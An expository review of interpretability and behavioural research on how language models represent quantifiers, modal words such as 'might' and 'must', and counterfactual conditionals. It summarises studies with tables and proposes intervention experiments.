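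Simple quantifier words seem to be monotone and conservative in all languages. They also seem to have a property called quantity, which means that their truth depends only on how many objects are in both sets, in just one of them, or in neither. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2019), in *Learnability and semantic universals*, asked whether languages favour such words because they are easier to learn. They trained small recurrent networks to judge quantified statements about scenes of up to 20 objects. The network received the objects one at a time, each with a label for its group (in both sets, only in A, only in B or in neither) and a label for the quantifier. For each pair of quantifiers, they trained 30 networks and compared how soon accuracy reached a high level and stayed there:

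| Property | Quantifier with the property | Quantifier without it | Learned earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | at least 4 | at least 6 or at most 2 | at least 4 |
| Monotonicity | at most 3 | at least 6 or at most 2 | at most 3 |
| Quantity | at least 3 | the first 3 | at least 3 |
| Quantity | at least 3 | the last 3 | at least 3 |
| Conservativity | not all | not only | no clear difference |
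| Conservativity | most | A is larger than B | no clear difference |

Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik had expected the results for conservativity. The network has to detect an object that is only in A to verify "not all", and one that is only in B to verify "not only". The network receives these two kinds of object as different labels, so neither quantifier should be harder. In an earlier experiment, however, children learned an invented word for "not all" faster than one for "not only". Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik suggest that conservativity comes from how grammar builds sentences rather than from how easy words are to learn.

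Complexity could also explain the monotonicity results, since "at least 6 or at most 2" is more complicated than "at least 4". Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik reply that nobody has a good independent measure of complexity. For example, "exactly 4" looks complicated if we define it as "at least 4 and at most 4", but we could instead define "at least 4" as "exactly 4 or more than 4". The experiments measured only the networks' answers. The researchers left it to future work to look inside the networks and see, for instance, whether they keep a running count for "most".

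### "Most postmen carry mail"

For language models, too, much of the evidence is behavioural. In 2022 James Michaelov and Benjamin Bergen reported that larger models did worse with "few". After "Few postmen carry", a model should prefer an untypical word such as "oil" to a typical one such as "mail", but larger models did so less often. Gupta (2023), in *Probing Quantifier Comprehension in Large Language Models*, reanalysed the same data and found almost the same trend without the quantifier, so the test had measured how strongly the models associated words such as "postmen" and "mail".

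Gupta therefore compared the probability of the same word after different quantifiers. "Mail" should be more likely after "most postmen carry" than after "few postmen carry", and "oil" less likely. Larger models did better, but the best, a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, scored only about 61 per cent, where guessing would give 50 per cent. When Gupta compared sentences with and without a quantifier, larger models did better with "few" and worse with "most". The result for "most" is hard to interpret because "Postmen carry mail" is already a generalisation. Adding "most" hardly changes its meaning, so a model could interpret both sentences correctly without making "mail" more likely. These models are several generations old, and a brief search found no repetition of the test on current ones.

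Behaviour can also show whether a network treats different quantifiers alike. In *SyGNS*, Yanaka, Mineshima and Inui (2021) trained small networks to translate sentences into logical formulas. The training sentences combined "one" with adjectives, adverbs and connectives, as in "One small tiger ran", but used "every" and "all" only in simpler sentences such as "Every tiger ran". A transformer translated new combinations with "a" almost perfectly, but got only 8 per cent exactly right with "every" and "all". When the training also included combinations with "two" and "every", it translated all the new combinations almost perfectly. It had apparently learned how adjectives work with each type of quantifier separately. The formulas do differ, since "every small tiger" requires an "if" where "one small tiger" requires an "and", but someone who understands "small" and "every" can understand "every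 small tiger" without having seen the two words together.

### Monotonicity and "ever"

Monotonicity also affects which words can occur in a sentence. We can say "every senator who had ever voted", but "some senator who had ever voted" sounds wrong. Words such as "ever" and "any" generally need a downward monotone environment. "Every" creates one in the phrase that follows it, and "not", "rarely" and "if" also create them.

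In *Language Models Use Monotonicity to Assess NPI Licensing* (2021), Jumelet, Denić and colleagues tested whether language models use this property. An NPI, or negative polarity item, is a word like "ever". They trained recurrent language models on Wikipedia and probed the activations just before where such a word would occur. The probe distinguished downward from upward environments with 97 per cent accuracy. When they trained it on all the other types of environment and tested it on "every" and "some", accuracy fell to 78 per cent. Accuracy on this second test was almost the same, 77 per cent, for models whose training text contained no words like "ever", so the models hadn't just learned where those words occur.

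They also ranked the 50,000 words in the model's vocabulary by how closely the vector used to score each word matched the probe's direction. For a probe trained on all the environments, 11 words such as "any" and "ever" had a median rank of 9. A word's score in these models depends on the dot product of its vector with the activation, so moving the activation along the probe's direction should make these words more likely. Jumelet and colleagues didn't intervene to test this. When they removed from the training text only the sentences in which such a word followed a quantifier, the models still preferred "every senator who had ever" to the version with "some" in 69 per cent of cases, down from 79 per cent.

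The models thus seem to have a general category for environments that permit "ever" and "any", and to use it when predicting words. But this category can't be the meaning of "every", because it also includes "no". Jumelet and colleagues leave open whether the models learn which inferences are valid in these environments or some other property they share. One could test this by copying the supposed monotonicity state from a sentence with "every" into one with "some". "Every senator voted" implies "Every young senator voted", but "Some senator voted" doesn't imply "Some young senator voted". If the state stands for monotonicity, copying it should make the model accept both the word "ever" and the invalid inference.

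### How GPT-2 completes a syllogism

A syllogism draws a conclusion from two quantified premises, as in "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are C." Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, removed the last letter and studied how GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, chooses between B and C. The process they found has four steps:

1. Some attention heads have a tendency to repeat the first premise, which favours B.
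2. Other heads detect that B has occurred twice.
3. A head in layer 11 uses this information to suppress B.
4. Further heads carry C to the end of the prompt, where it becomes the likelier answer.

To find these steps, they replaced the second B with an unrelated letter, which breaks the argument, and restored the original activations one part at a time. Replacing the circuit's heads with their average activations reduced performance, and keeping only those heads restored it. The circuit also worked when they replaced "All … are" with "Each … is". With real words, the circuit was still necessary, but not sufficient when the premises were false, as in "All pilots are people. All people are blond."

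This is good evidence of use, but the circuit may use only the positions and repetitions of the letters. The prompt already contains the conclusion's quantifier, so the model only has to supply a letter. The rule "choose the letter that has occurred only once" would give the right answer in all 15 valid forms of syllogism that Kim and colleagues tested. It would also complete "All A are B. Some B are C. Therefore, some A are" with C, which doesn't follow, because the B that are C might not be A.

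The results for the other forms point the same way. The circuit was necessary and sufficient for all four forms on which the model was at least 60 per cent accurate, three of which contain "some". But accuracy depended heavily on the order of the terms:

| Premises | Conclusion | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Some B are A. All B are C. | Some A are C. | 84% |
| Some A are B. All B are C. | Some A are C. | 43% |
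| No A are B. All C are B. | No A are C. | 4% |

"Some B are A" and "Some A are B" mean the same thing, so a model that used the meaning of "some" should do equally well on the first two arguments. The difference between them makes sense if the model repeats phrases, because the second argument already contains "some A are", followed by B, and the first does not. Kim and colleagues found similar suppression in several other models, including Llama-3.2-1B, which always preferred the right letter in the "all" form. They conclude that these models have transferable reasoning mechanisms but not general, abstract logical operations. A better test of "all" would change the second premise from "All B are C" to "Some B are C" and ask whether the conclusion follows, so that the answer depends on the quantifier.

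### Selecting, counting and comparing

More recent work has found something like one part of a quantifier. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) studied tasks in which a model must pick out the list items that meet a condition. They found a few attention heads that carry a compact representation of the condition. When they copied this representation into a prompt with a different list, even in another format or language, the model applied the same condition. In some situations, models instead seem to check each item as they read it and store the result with the item, as in the yes-or-no columns in the table of five objects.

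Such a state could select the keys, but it wouldn't determine whether every key or most keys are in the chest. For "most", a model would also need to count or estimate two quantities and compare them. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses activation patching on character-counting tasks, and *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) examines how written reasoning improves counting in long texts. A brief search of the literature from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that traces "most" from the selection of a set to the comparison of two quantities.

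The closest internal test of how quantifiers combine is in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), which extended interchange interventions from negation to sentences with several quantifiers. It trained BERT and a recurrent network to judge the logical relation between pairs of these sentences, then compared both networks with algorithms that compute the answer from the sentences' parts. Swapping activations changed BERT's answers partly as the algorithms predict, but the recurrent network didn't match the algorithms. This is some evidence of composition, but only in a network trained on this exact task.

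### "Every guest ate some cake"

When a sentence has two quantifiers, its meaning can depend on which one has wider scope. "Every guest ate some cake" can mean that each guest ate one of the cakes, perhaps a different one each time, or that there was a particular cake that all of them ate:

- "every" has wider scope: ∀g ∃c Ate(g, c)
- "some" has wider scope: ∃c ∀g Ate(g, c)

Here ∀g means "for every guest g" and ∃c means "there is a cake c such that". With three guests, the readings compare as follows:

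| What happened | "Every" wider | "Some" wider |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, Greg and Mia all ate the lemon cake. | true | true |
| Ann and Greg ate the lemon cake, and Mia ate the chocolate cake. | true | false |
| Ann and Greg ate the lemon cake, and Mia ate nothing. | false | false |

The two readings differ in truth value only in the middle case. The "some"-wider reading is never true alone, because if all the guests ate the same cake, each of them ate a cake.

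*Stochastic LLMs do not Understand Language* (2023) describes informal tests of this kind. A model apparently read "Every senator in a key electoral state voted for the amendment" as being about a single state, although most readers would think of several. *Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs* (2025) studies how language learners and language models interpret such sentences. Yanaka and colleagues' networks produced formulas with explicit scope, but the subject always had the wider scope, so the networks never had to choose between readings. The same brief search found no experiment that changes quantifier scope inside a model.

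Such an experiment could put one of two introductions before the sentence about the guests. "Each guest chose their own dessert" suggests that "every" has wider scope, and "One cake was a great success" suggests that "some" does. The researcher would look for a state that differs between the two runs while the model reads the sentence, then copy it from the "great success" run into the other. If the state carries scope, the answers should change as follows:

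| Question | Before copying | After copying |
|---|---|---|
| Must there be a cake that all the guests ate? | no | yes |
| Could it be that no cake was eaten by all the guests? | yes | no |
| Did Mia eat any cake? | yes | yes |
| If Ann ate only the lemon cake, must Mia have eaten some of it? | no | yes |

A general bias towards "yes" would not explain the change in the second row. The third row is a check that the model still applies "every" to Mia.

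The copied state might still contain only the idea of a popular cake. To test this, the researcher should also copy it into "Every student read some book", without an introduction, and check whether the model answers that all the students read the same book. Even if it does, the state could be giving wider scope either to "some" or to whichever phrase comes later, because "some" comes second in both sentences. Copying the state into "Some guest ate every cake" would separate these possibilities. The model should answer that a single guest ate all the cakes if the state gives "some" wider scope, and that a different guest could have eaten each cake if it gives the later phrase wider scope.

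## Do models represent what is possible, impossible or necessary?

Logicians treat "might" and "must" much like "some" and "every", except that "might" and "must" range over possible situations instead of objects. Researchers have found directions inside language models that separate possible events from impossible ones, and others that make a model sound more or less hesitant. An internal state that represents "might" would be different from both, though the three are easy to confuse.

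The owner of a lottery ticket can be certain that it might win and almost certain that it won't. So someone can be sure of a "might" statement while having very little confidence in the same statement without "might". Confidence also differs from possibility. Nobody has computed the digit of pi in position 10¹⁰⁰, and a sensible person would give "It is 7" a probability of 0.1. But the digits of pi couldn't have been different, so the statement is either necessary or impossible. A sentence can also describe a possible event without using a word for possibility, for example "Someone chilled a drink using snow".

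### Are impossible events just improbable sentences?

Language models assign probabilities to sentences, so perhaps they simply give descriptions of impossible events a low probability. To test this, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Shades of Zero*, wrote 70 beginnings of phrases and gave each one four endings:

| Beginning | Probable | Improbable | Impossible | Inconceivable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
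| chilling a drink using | ice | snow | fire | yesterday |
| baking a cake inside | an oven | an airfryer | a freezer | a sigh |
| washing your hair with | shampoo | detergent | a rainbow | applause |

Impossible events break a law of nature, while inconceivable ones involve a category mistake, such as treating a day as something that could cool a drink. When 149 people sorted the phrases, they agreed with the researchers' labels 96 per cent of the time for probable events, 55 for improbable, 63 for impossible and 83 for inconceivable. Another 50 people rated how likely the events were, from 0 to 100. Impossible events averaged 5.0 and inconceivable ones 4.2, a difference too small to explain how people tell the two apart.

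For the models, Hu and colleagues measured surprisal,

S(c | p) = −log P(c | p)

where p is the beginning and c the ending, and averaged it over the tokens of the ending. With logarithms to base 2, an ending with probability 1/4 has a surprisal of 2, and one with probability 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10. In five models, from a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to a Llama-3 with 70 billion, average surprisal rose from probable to improbable to impossible to inconceivable endings. A simpler model based on counts of word sequences in 2.6 trillion tokens of text didn't separate these categories, so the neural networks had learned more than which words occur together.

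These are averages, and individual sentences can be misleading. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of sentences such as "the car was given a parking ticket by the explorer" and "the car was given a parking ticket by the brake". Only the explorer could give a parking ticket, but brakes have more to do with cars. On pairs like this, every model tested gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time. In the Pythia family, neither more parameters (up to 12 billion) nor more training raised accuracy above chance. Sentence probability therefore reflects both whether an event is possible and how well the words fit the topic, and the topic can outweigh possibility.

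### Modal difference vectors

Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for the same four categories in the activations of 11 models from the GPT-2, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-2 families. They turned Hu and colleagues' phrases into sentences and recorded the activation at the full stop. For each pair of categories they computed

v̄ = (1/n) Σ (r₊ − r₋)

where r₊ and r₋ are the activations for two sentences that differ only in their ending, and n is the number of such pairs. They call v̄ a modal difference vector. Like the truth direction θ, it is a difference between two averages.

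Given a new pair of sentences, Lepori and colleagues assign the one with the larger dot product with v̄ to the first category and the other to the second. They chose the layer for each vector by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting the vector on four fifths of the pairs and testing it on the rest.

They then applied the vectors to three datasets that other researchers had written:

- One contains impossible events from biology, such as being born with two wings.
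- Another uses the same words in a different order, as in "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher".
- The third has misleading associations like those of the brake and the explorer. For example, either a traveler or a microscope funds scientific research.

(Lepori and colleagues count the laptop and the microscope as inconceivable, whereas Michaelov and colleagues call such events impossible.)

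For comparison, Lepori and colleagues also classified the sentences by their probability, by random directions, and by principal components, the directions along which activations vary most on ordinary text. In the five models with at least 2 billion parameters, the difference vectors did at least as well as probability on every distinction the datasets covered. The vectors and probability both did well on the reversed sentences, but only the vectors and the principal components did well on the microscope and the traveler, where probability systematically favoured the microscope. The six smaller models gave mixed results, and in them probability separated probable sentences from inconceivable ones better than the vectors did. Sentence probabilities therefore partly obscure information that the larger models contain about the categories.

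Lepori and colleagues found that the distinctions appeared in the same order from small models to large ones, from early layers to late ones, and over the training of OLMo-2-7B. Models first separated inconceivable events from the rest, then probable events from impossible ones, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible. Hu and colleagues had also found that, in a model's sentence probabilities, the distinction between improbable and impossible events emerged late, and they note that young children often judge improbable events to be impossible.

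People don't always agree on what is possible, and the vectors reflect this too. Lepori and colleagues described each sentence by its dot products with three of the vectors, then fitted a regression to predict how many people would put it in each category. They always left out the sentence they were predicting. The table gives some of their results for Gemma-2-9B:

| "Someone is about to …" | People who called it possible | Predicted from vectors | Predicted from sentence probability |
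|---|---|---|---|
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

Sentence probability was at a disadvantage because it gave the regression only one number, while the vectors gave it three. But the vectors also predicted people's answers better than three principal components or three random directions did.

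### Do the vectors stand for possibility?

None of the sentences Lepori and colleagues used to find the vectors contains "might", "must" or "possible", so the vectors could at most mark whether an event is possible. They may not even do that, because the possible events in these sentences can also be true. "Someone chilled a drink using snow" is possible, but it is also true, since somebody has surely done it, while the sentence about fire counts as false. The vector that separates improbable from impossible events could therefore be a truth direction, which Lepori and colleagues didn't test. They could test this with "Someone has walked on Mars", which is false but possible. The vector should group it with the sentence about snow if it tracks possibility, or with the sentence about fire if it tracks truth.

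The vector that separates impossible from inconceivable events might just detect abstract nouns, because the inconceivable endings are words such as "yesterday", "sigh" and "applause". Its scores correlated mainly with how easily people could picture a sentence and how much it made them think of physical objects and places. Lepori and colleagues suggest that people may use imagination to tell the impossible from the inconceivable, but abstract nouns would produce the same correlations. None of the three outside datasets contains both categories, so they couldn't show which explanation is right. The evidence is stronger for the vector that separates probable from inconceivable events, because it also worked for laptops and microscopes, which are easy to picture.

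"Impossible" here also means impossible under the laws of nature, or at least under what most people think those laws are, since a gas refrigerator does chill drinks using fire. In a story with magic flames that freeze whatever they touch, characters can chill a drink with fire. How a vector classifies that event would show whether it tracks the real world or what the text allows.

The four categories also leave out necessity. A statement is necessary if its negation is impossible. If nobody can chill a drink using fire, then "Nobody has chilled a drink using fire" is necessary, whereas "Nobody has chilled a drink using snow" is false but possible. Researchers could test how the vectors classify these two sentences. If they classify each sentence the same way as the event it mentions, the vectors reflect the event but not the negation, much like the polarity-sensitive truth direction.

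Lepori and colleagues also made a preliminary attempt to steer two models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B. They added a difference vector, multiplied by five, to the activations at every position while the model completed 30 sentences. After "Someone fed the child with a", Gemma normally produced words such as "spoon". It produced "song" and "snake" when steered towards the impossible, and "smile" when steered towards the inconceivable. Other cases were less convincing. For example, when Llama was steered towards the inconceivable, it completed a sentence about what someone used to destroy a building with "weapon" or "gun".

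Overall, the unsteered model gave the improbable continuations a lower probability than normal ones, the impossible ones a lower probability still and the inconceivable ones the lowest. But a large enough disturbance in any direction can make a model write strange things, and the experiment didn't compare the vectors with random ones of the same length. Testing whether the model uses these distinctions would require keeping the text the same and shifting only the model's internal state. After a shift towards the impossible, a model that has read about the drink and the snow should answer "no" when asked whether this could really happen, and "yes" when asked whether it breaks a law of nature.

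### "Must" as "not possibly not"

"Must" and "might" are duals, which means that each can replace the other if we add "not" in two places:

must p = not (might (not p))

might p = not (must (not p))

*Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance* (2025) builds this relationship into its dataset by defining possibility through necessity. With the key, it works like this:

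| What we know | It must be in the chest | It might not be in the chest | It might be in the chest | It can't be in the chest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is in the chest | true | false | true | false |
| Nothing about where it is | false | true | true | false |
| It is somewhere else | false | true | false | true |

"Must be" is true exactly when "might not be" is false, and "might be" is true exactly when "can't be" is false.

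A model couldn't capture how "not" and "must" combine by adding one vector for each word. "It is not the case that the key must be in the chest" and "It must be the case that the key is not in the chest" contain the same words, so they would get the same sum, although only the first is true when we know nothing about where the key is. "Not the case that it must be" and "might not be" would get different sums, although they mean the same thing. The model has to represent which operator applies to which part of the sentence.

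An interchange intervention could test for this. The researcher copies the supposed state for "must" into a sentence with "might" and asks whether the key could be in the chest:

| Original sentence | Answer before copying | Answer after copying |
|---|---|---|
| It might be that the key is not in the chest. | yes | no |
| It is not the case that the key might be in the chest. | no | yes |

The same state should change the answer in opposite directions, depending on where "not" appears. A state that only represented certainty or made the model output "no" wouldn't do this. Nobody seems to have run such a test on a language model.

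### How models reason with "might" and "must"

The behavioural evidence suggests that models can know the rule of duality without applying it everywhere. Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024), in *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked 29 models whether certain conclusions follow from certain premises. Most models correctly inferred "It's not the case that Mary must have been at the wedding" from "Mary might not have been at the wedding", and the other way round. But many gave different verdicts on these two arguments:

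- Fido is inside or must be in the garden. It's not the case that he must be in the garden. So he is inside.
- Fido is inside or must be in the garden. He might not be in the garden. So he is inside.

Neither conclusion seems to follow. If we know only that Fido is in one of the two places, we can accept the premises of both arguments without knowing that he is inside. Many models, including versions of GPT-4, accepted the argument with "must" and rejected the one with "might". This is inconsistent, because the same models agreed that "might not" implies "not must". Asking about all three inferences in one conversation often didn't remove the inconsistency. Holliday and colleagues suggest that models overgeneralise a familiar pattern, "p or q, not q, so p", which the argument with "must" matches word for word. Testing duality only as a one-step inference would miss this inconsistency.

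Almost all the models also accepted an inference that confuses the scope of "must" and "or". For example, "The keys must be upstairs or downstairs" doesn't imply "Either the keys must be upstairs or they must be downstairs". The same mistake would be to infer from "Every guest ate cake or fruit" that either every guest ate cake or every guest ate fruit.

These models were from 2024. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) presents a more recent benchmark that also covers "probably". It tests 29 models, most of them with public weights, on 14,320 yes-or-no questions. "The key is probably in the chest" implies "The key might be in the chest", but not the reverse. "Probably p" and "probably q" together do not imply "probably both". If p and q are independent and each has a probability of 0.6, the probability of both is only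 0.36.

Hasan and colleagues score each model by the lower of two accuracies, one on questions whose correct answer is "yes" and one on questions whose correct answer is "no". A model that always answers "yes" therefore scores 0. Only nine of the models scored above chance, and most preferred one answer whatever the inference. Negating a question with "not correct" instead of "incorrect" could change accuracy by up to 64 percentage points. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that part of this gap may come from English usage, since "Is it not correct that …?" can invite the answer "yes". Any intervention on an internal state supposed to represent "must" would therefore need to control for a general bias towards "yes" or "no".

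### Obligations and conclusions

"Alex must be at school" can mean that he has to go or that he is evidently there. Linguists call senses to do with obligation, permission and ability root, and those to do with knowledge epistemic. For both "may" and "must", the sense determines which possible worlds are accessible.

Başar, Matusevych and colleagues (2026), in *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models*, studied how seven models represent the senses of "may" and "must". They summed the activations at each word over the last four layers and averaged these sums separately for each of the word's two senses. They then assigned each new occurrence the sense whose average it most resembled. The table shows the accuracy for Pythia, the largest of the seven with 6.9 billion parameters, and for RoBERTa, a smaller model that also processes the words after "may" or "must". The sentences with and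 without context come from different datasets.

| Sense | Pythia, with context | Pythia, without context | RoBERTa, without context |
|---|---|---|---|
| "may", root | 90% | 27% | 95% |
| "may", epistemic | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| "must", root | 93% | 98% | 95% |
| "must", epistemic | 93% | 19% | 87% |

Without context, Pythia's activations favoured the more common sense of each word. According to corpus studies that Başar and colleagues cite, "may" is epistemic 83 per cent of the time in mostly written American English, and "must" has its root sense 84 per cent of the time. Pythia processes text from left to right, so at "must" its only earlier context is "Alex". RoBERTa can also use later words such as "be" or "have", which may explain its better results.

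This shows that the sense can be detected in the activations, though perhaps not for the sentences with context. An earlier sentence that suggests an obligation is likely to be about rules, so the activations at "must" might reflect only that topic. The method also treats "may" and "must" separately, so it tests which possibilities the model treats as relevant, but not whether the model represents the difference between something being true in some of them ("may") and in all of them ("must").

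The two senses also support different inferences. If someone says "Alex must be at school" because his coat and bag are gone, they are concluding that he is there, but if they mean that his parents insist on it, he may still be at home. This affects Hasan and colleagues' benchmark, which treats "Savir must be at the party" as implying that he will probably be there. A model that interprets "must" as an obligation could reasonably reject that inference.

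"Ought" is usually about obligation, and as with "must", the position of "not" matters. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) compares reasoning about norms with reasoning about knowledge, using six forms of each that vary the operator and its negation. Sentences about norms and knowledge could also help researchers test whether a model has one state that means "in all the relevant possibilities". They would take the state for "must" from "Visitors must sign in" and use it to replace the state for "may" in "Judging by the lights, Ann may be at home". If the state represents only this meaning, the model should now output that Ann is at home. If it also represents obligation, the model might output that she has to stay there.

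### Hesitation and uncertainty

Models also use words like "maybe" to express doubt about their own answers. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, define the doubt that an answer expresses as

VU(U | C) = 1 − Pr(P | U, C)

where C is the question, U is the answer, and Pr(P | U, C) is how probable a listener would find the claim P after hearing the answer. If "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" leaves a listener 40 per cent confident that the city is Bournemouth, the expressed uncertainty is 0.6. In practice, another language model estimates this number.

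Ji and colleagues looked for a direction that represents how hesitantly a model answers. In three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, they averaged the activations at the end of questions that the model answered hesitantly and subtracted the average for questions it answered confidently. Adding the resulting direction made the answers more hesitant, and subtracting it made them more assertive. A direction from one set of quiz questions also worked on two other sets, so this is good evidence that the direction controls how hesitant the models' answers sound.

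A model can express more or less uncertainty than it has about the answer. Ji and colleagues measured uncertainty about the answer by asking the same question several times and grouping the answers by meaning. If all the answers name Bournemouth, the entropy of the groups is 0, and if half name Bournemouth and half name Luton, it is 1 bit. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between this measure and expressed uncertainty was 0.59, 0.38 and 0.05 on the three sets of questions. Some of the mismatch may come from the measure, because a model that answers "I don't know" every time has an entropy of 0. But the models also gave many wrong answers confidently even though their answers varied between attempts. When Ji and colleagues used the direction to bring the two kinds of uncertainty closer together, confident wrong answers fell by about 30 per cent on average.

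A direction may make a model write "maybe" without carrying the meaning of "might". Some of the most hesitant answers, such as "I don't know", don't say that anything is possible. To test what the direction changes, researchers could give a model the text "The key is in the chest" and add the direction while the model tells Ann where to look. If the direction only makes the model sound less sure, the model should still send her only to the chest. If it makes the model represent the key as only possibly in the chest, the model should also tell her where else to look in case the chest is empty.

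## Can an internal state stand for what would have happened?

"Might" usually leaves a possibility open, whereas "would have" is typically about something that did not come about. Linguists call conditionals with "would have" subjunctive or counterfactual, and those with a plain "if" indicative. The earlier pair of sentences about Oswald has one of each:

- If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, someone else did.
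- If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, someone else would have.

Both sentences connect the same two ideas, but most people accept the first and reject the second. So to distinguish them, a model needs more than a state for each idea and a single state for "if".

A truth table can't provide the meaning of "would have" either. Suppose nobody struck a dry match. "If someone had struck it, it would have lit" is true, and "If someone had struck it, it would have turned to gold" is false, although both parts of each sentence are false. Whether each sentence is true depends on how striking the match is connected to the outcome.

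### Three things called "counterfactual"

Researchers who study language models use "counterfactual" for at least three things. One is a false statement in a prompt, such as "iPhone was developed by Google". Another is a change an experimenter makes to a model or its input. For instance, *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) defines a counterfactual output as one the model might have generated from a different prompt. The third is a conditional that the model represents, such as the sentence about what would have happened without Oswald.

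Neither a model's use of false statements nor an experimenter's changes to its internal state is evidence that the model represents what would have happened. A false statement can be a lie, a mistake or a line from a novel, and a model can repeat it without working out what else would be different if it were true. Any physical system would have behaved in particular ways in other circumstances, whether or not it represents them. A kettle would have boiled sooner with less water in it, but it doesn't represent this. Every intervention described so far, including those on "not" and "or", shows how the model would have behaved if its internal state had been different. Researchers can use interventions to test whether a model represents "would have", but intervening is not enough to show that it does.

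### Apple against Google

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) is a study of the first kind. It gave models prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", using 10,000 facts that the models completed correctly without the false statement. When the false statement was included, GPT-2 Small ranked the false word above the correct one in 96 per cent of cases, and the larger Pythia-6.9B did so in about 70 per cent.

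To see how this happens, Ortu and colleagues converted the output of each part of GPT-2 into scores for the two words. In the early layers, information about "Apple" was strongest at the position of "iPhone", and information about "Google" at the position of "Google". Attention heads in later layers then brought both to the end of the prompt. Several heads copied "Google". Two others, in layers 10 and 11, also attended mainly to "Google", but they favoured "Apple" by lowering the score of "Google" rather than raising that of "Apple". When the researchers multiplied these two heads' attention to "Google" by five, the model gave the factual answer in 50 per cent of cases instead of 4. A similar change to three heads in Pythia raised the share of factual answers from 30 to 50 per cent.

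This is good evidence about how a model chooses between a remembered word and a word in its prompt, but not that the model supposes that Google developed the iPhone, because the experiment scored only the next word. Someone who supposed this would also expect other things to be different, such as which company's shops sold the phone. The model also favored the true word more often when the false word resembled it, and that resemblance would be an odd basis for deciding what follows from a supposition.

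### Cats, cabbages and cue words

The first systematic tests of counterfactual conditionals came from psycholinguistics. Heather Ferguson and Anthony Sanford tracked people's eye movements as they read about imaginary situations, and Li, Yu and Ettinger (2022), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, adapted their sentences to test five language models. An expanded version, Li, Yu and Ettinger (2023), gives this example: "If cats were vegetarians, people would love them. Families would feed cats with". The models had to choose between "fish" and "cabbages". In a second condition, the text began "Because cats are carnivores", so "fish" was correct.

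All five models preferred "cabbages" more often after the sentence about vegetarians. But this could be because "vegetarians" makes "cabbages" more likely, whatever the rest of the text says. Li and colleagues therefore added a condition that kept the conditional but continued with "In reality, families feed cats with", where "fish" is correct again. The table shows how often each model preferred words like "cabbages" on more than 10,000 computer-generated items:

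| Model | "If cats were vegetarians" (should be high) | "Because cats are carnivores" (should be low) | "If cats were vegetarians … In reality" (should be low) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 54% | 30% | 52% |
| GPT-3 | 71% | 3% | 28% |
| BERT | 34% | 14% | 39% |
| RoBERTa | 61% | 27% | 57% |
| MPNet | 67% | 16% | 58% |

Only GPT-3 responded strongly to "In reality". The other models mostly followed the cue word. Without any introduction, GPT-3 preferred "cabbages" 15 per cent of the time. With the introduction, it still preferred "cabbages" about twice as often.

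A third experiment replaced the cats with "pets", so that knowledge about cats would not help. "If the pets were vegetarians" suggests that they are not, so "In fact, people feed the pets with" should then be followed by "fish". GPT-3 chose "fish" in 48 per cent of cases, compared with 32 per cent after "Because the pets are vegetarians", so its choices reflected the difference between "if" and "because". But it chose "fish" in 74 per cent of cases when no sentence came before the prompt, so a sentence implying that the pets are not vegetarians made "fish" less likely.

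These models are now several generations old, and newer ones are much better at distinguishing stated hypotheticals from reality. But even a perfect score would be limited evidence. Li and colleagues point out that GPT-3 may only have learned how words like "if" and "because" change how strongly other nearby words are associated. The task doesn't require a model to work out which facts about cats would change with their diet and which would stay the same.

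### A tag for hypothetical statements

The easiest thing to find inside a model is a response to the phrase itself. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) examined a sparse autoencoder entry labelled as responding to "would have" and similar expressions. It was most active on "have" after "would", and less active on "would be" and "could have". Strengthening it made the model fill its answers with hypothetical statements, even after a factual beginning like "Photosynthesis is characterized by". The entry detects the wording and appears able to produce it, but this doesn't show that the model can tell a true counterfactual from a false one.

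*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) reports a more abstract state. The researchers told models that a cup is blue in reality, then gave it a different colour in another setting: a painting, a dream, Alice's beliefs, yesterday, or a hypothetical introduced by "if things were different". Probes could read both colours from the activation at a later mention of the cup.

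Steele and colleagues then searched for a small set of directions that determines which colour the model outputs. If the columns of R are these directions, at right angles to one another, the intervention is

h′ = h + RRᵀ(h_d − h)

where h is the original activation and h_d the activation from another run. The formula replaces only the part of h that lies along the chosen directions. Training adjusts R, but not the model, until the replacement switches the model's answer to the colour from the other setting. In Qwen2.5-3B, four learned directions switched the answer every time on new examples, while a single random direction did so in 58 per cent of cases.

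In three small models, eight directions learned from one kind of setting also switched the answers for other kinds in roughly 80 to 90 per cent of cases, compared with 28 to 38 per cent for eight random directions. The models therefore seem to use much the same tag to mark which statements belong to which setting.

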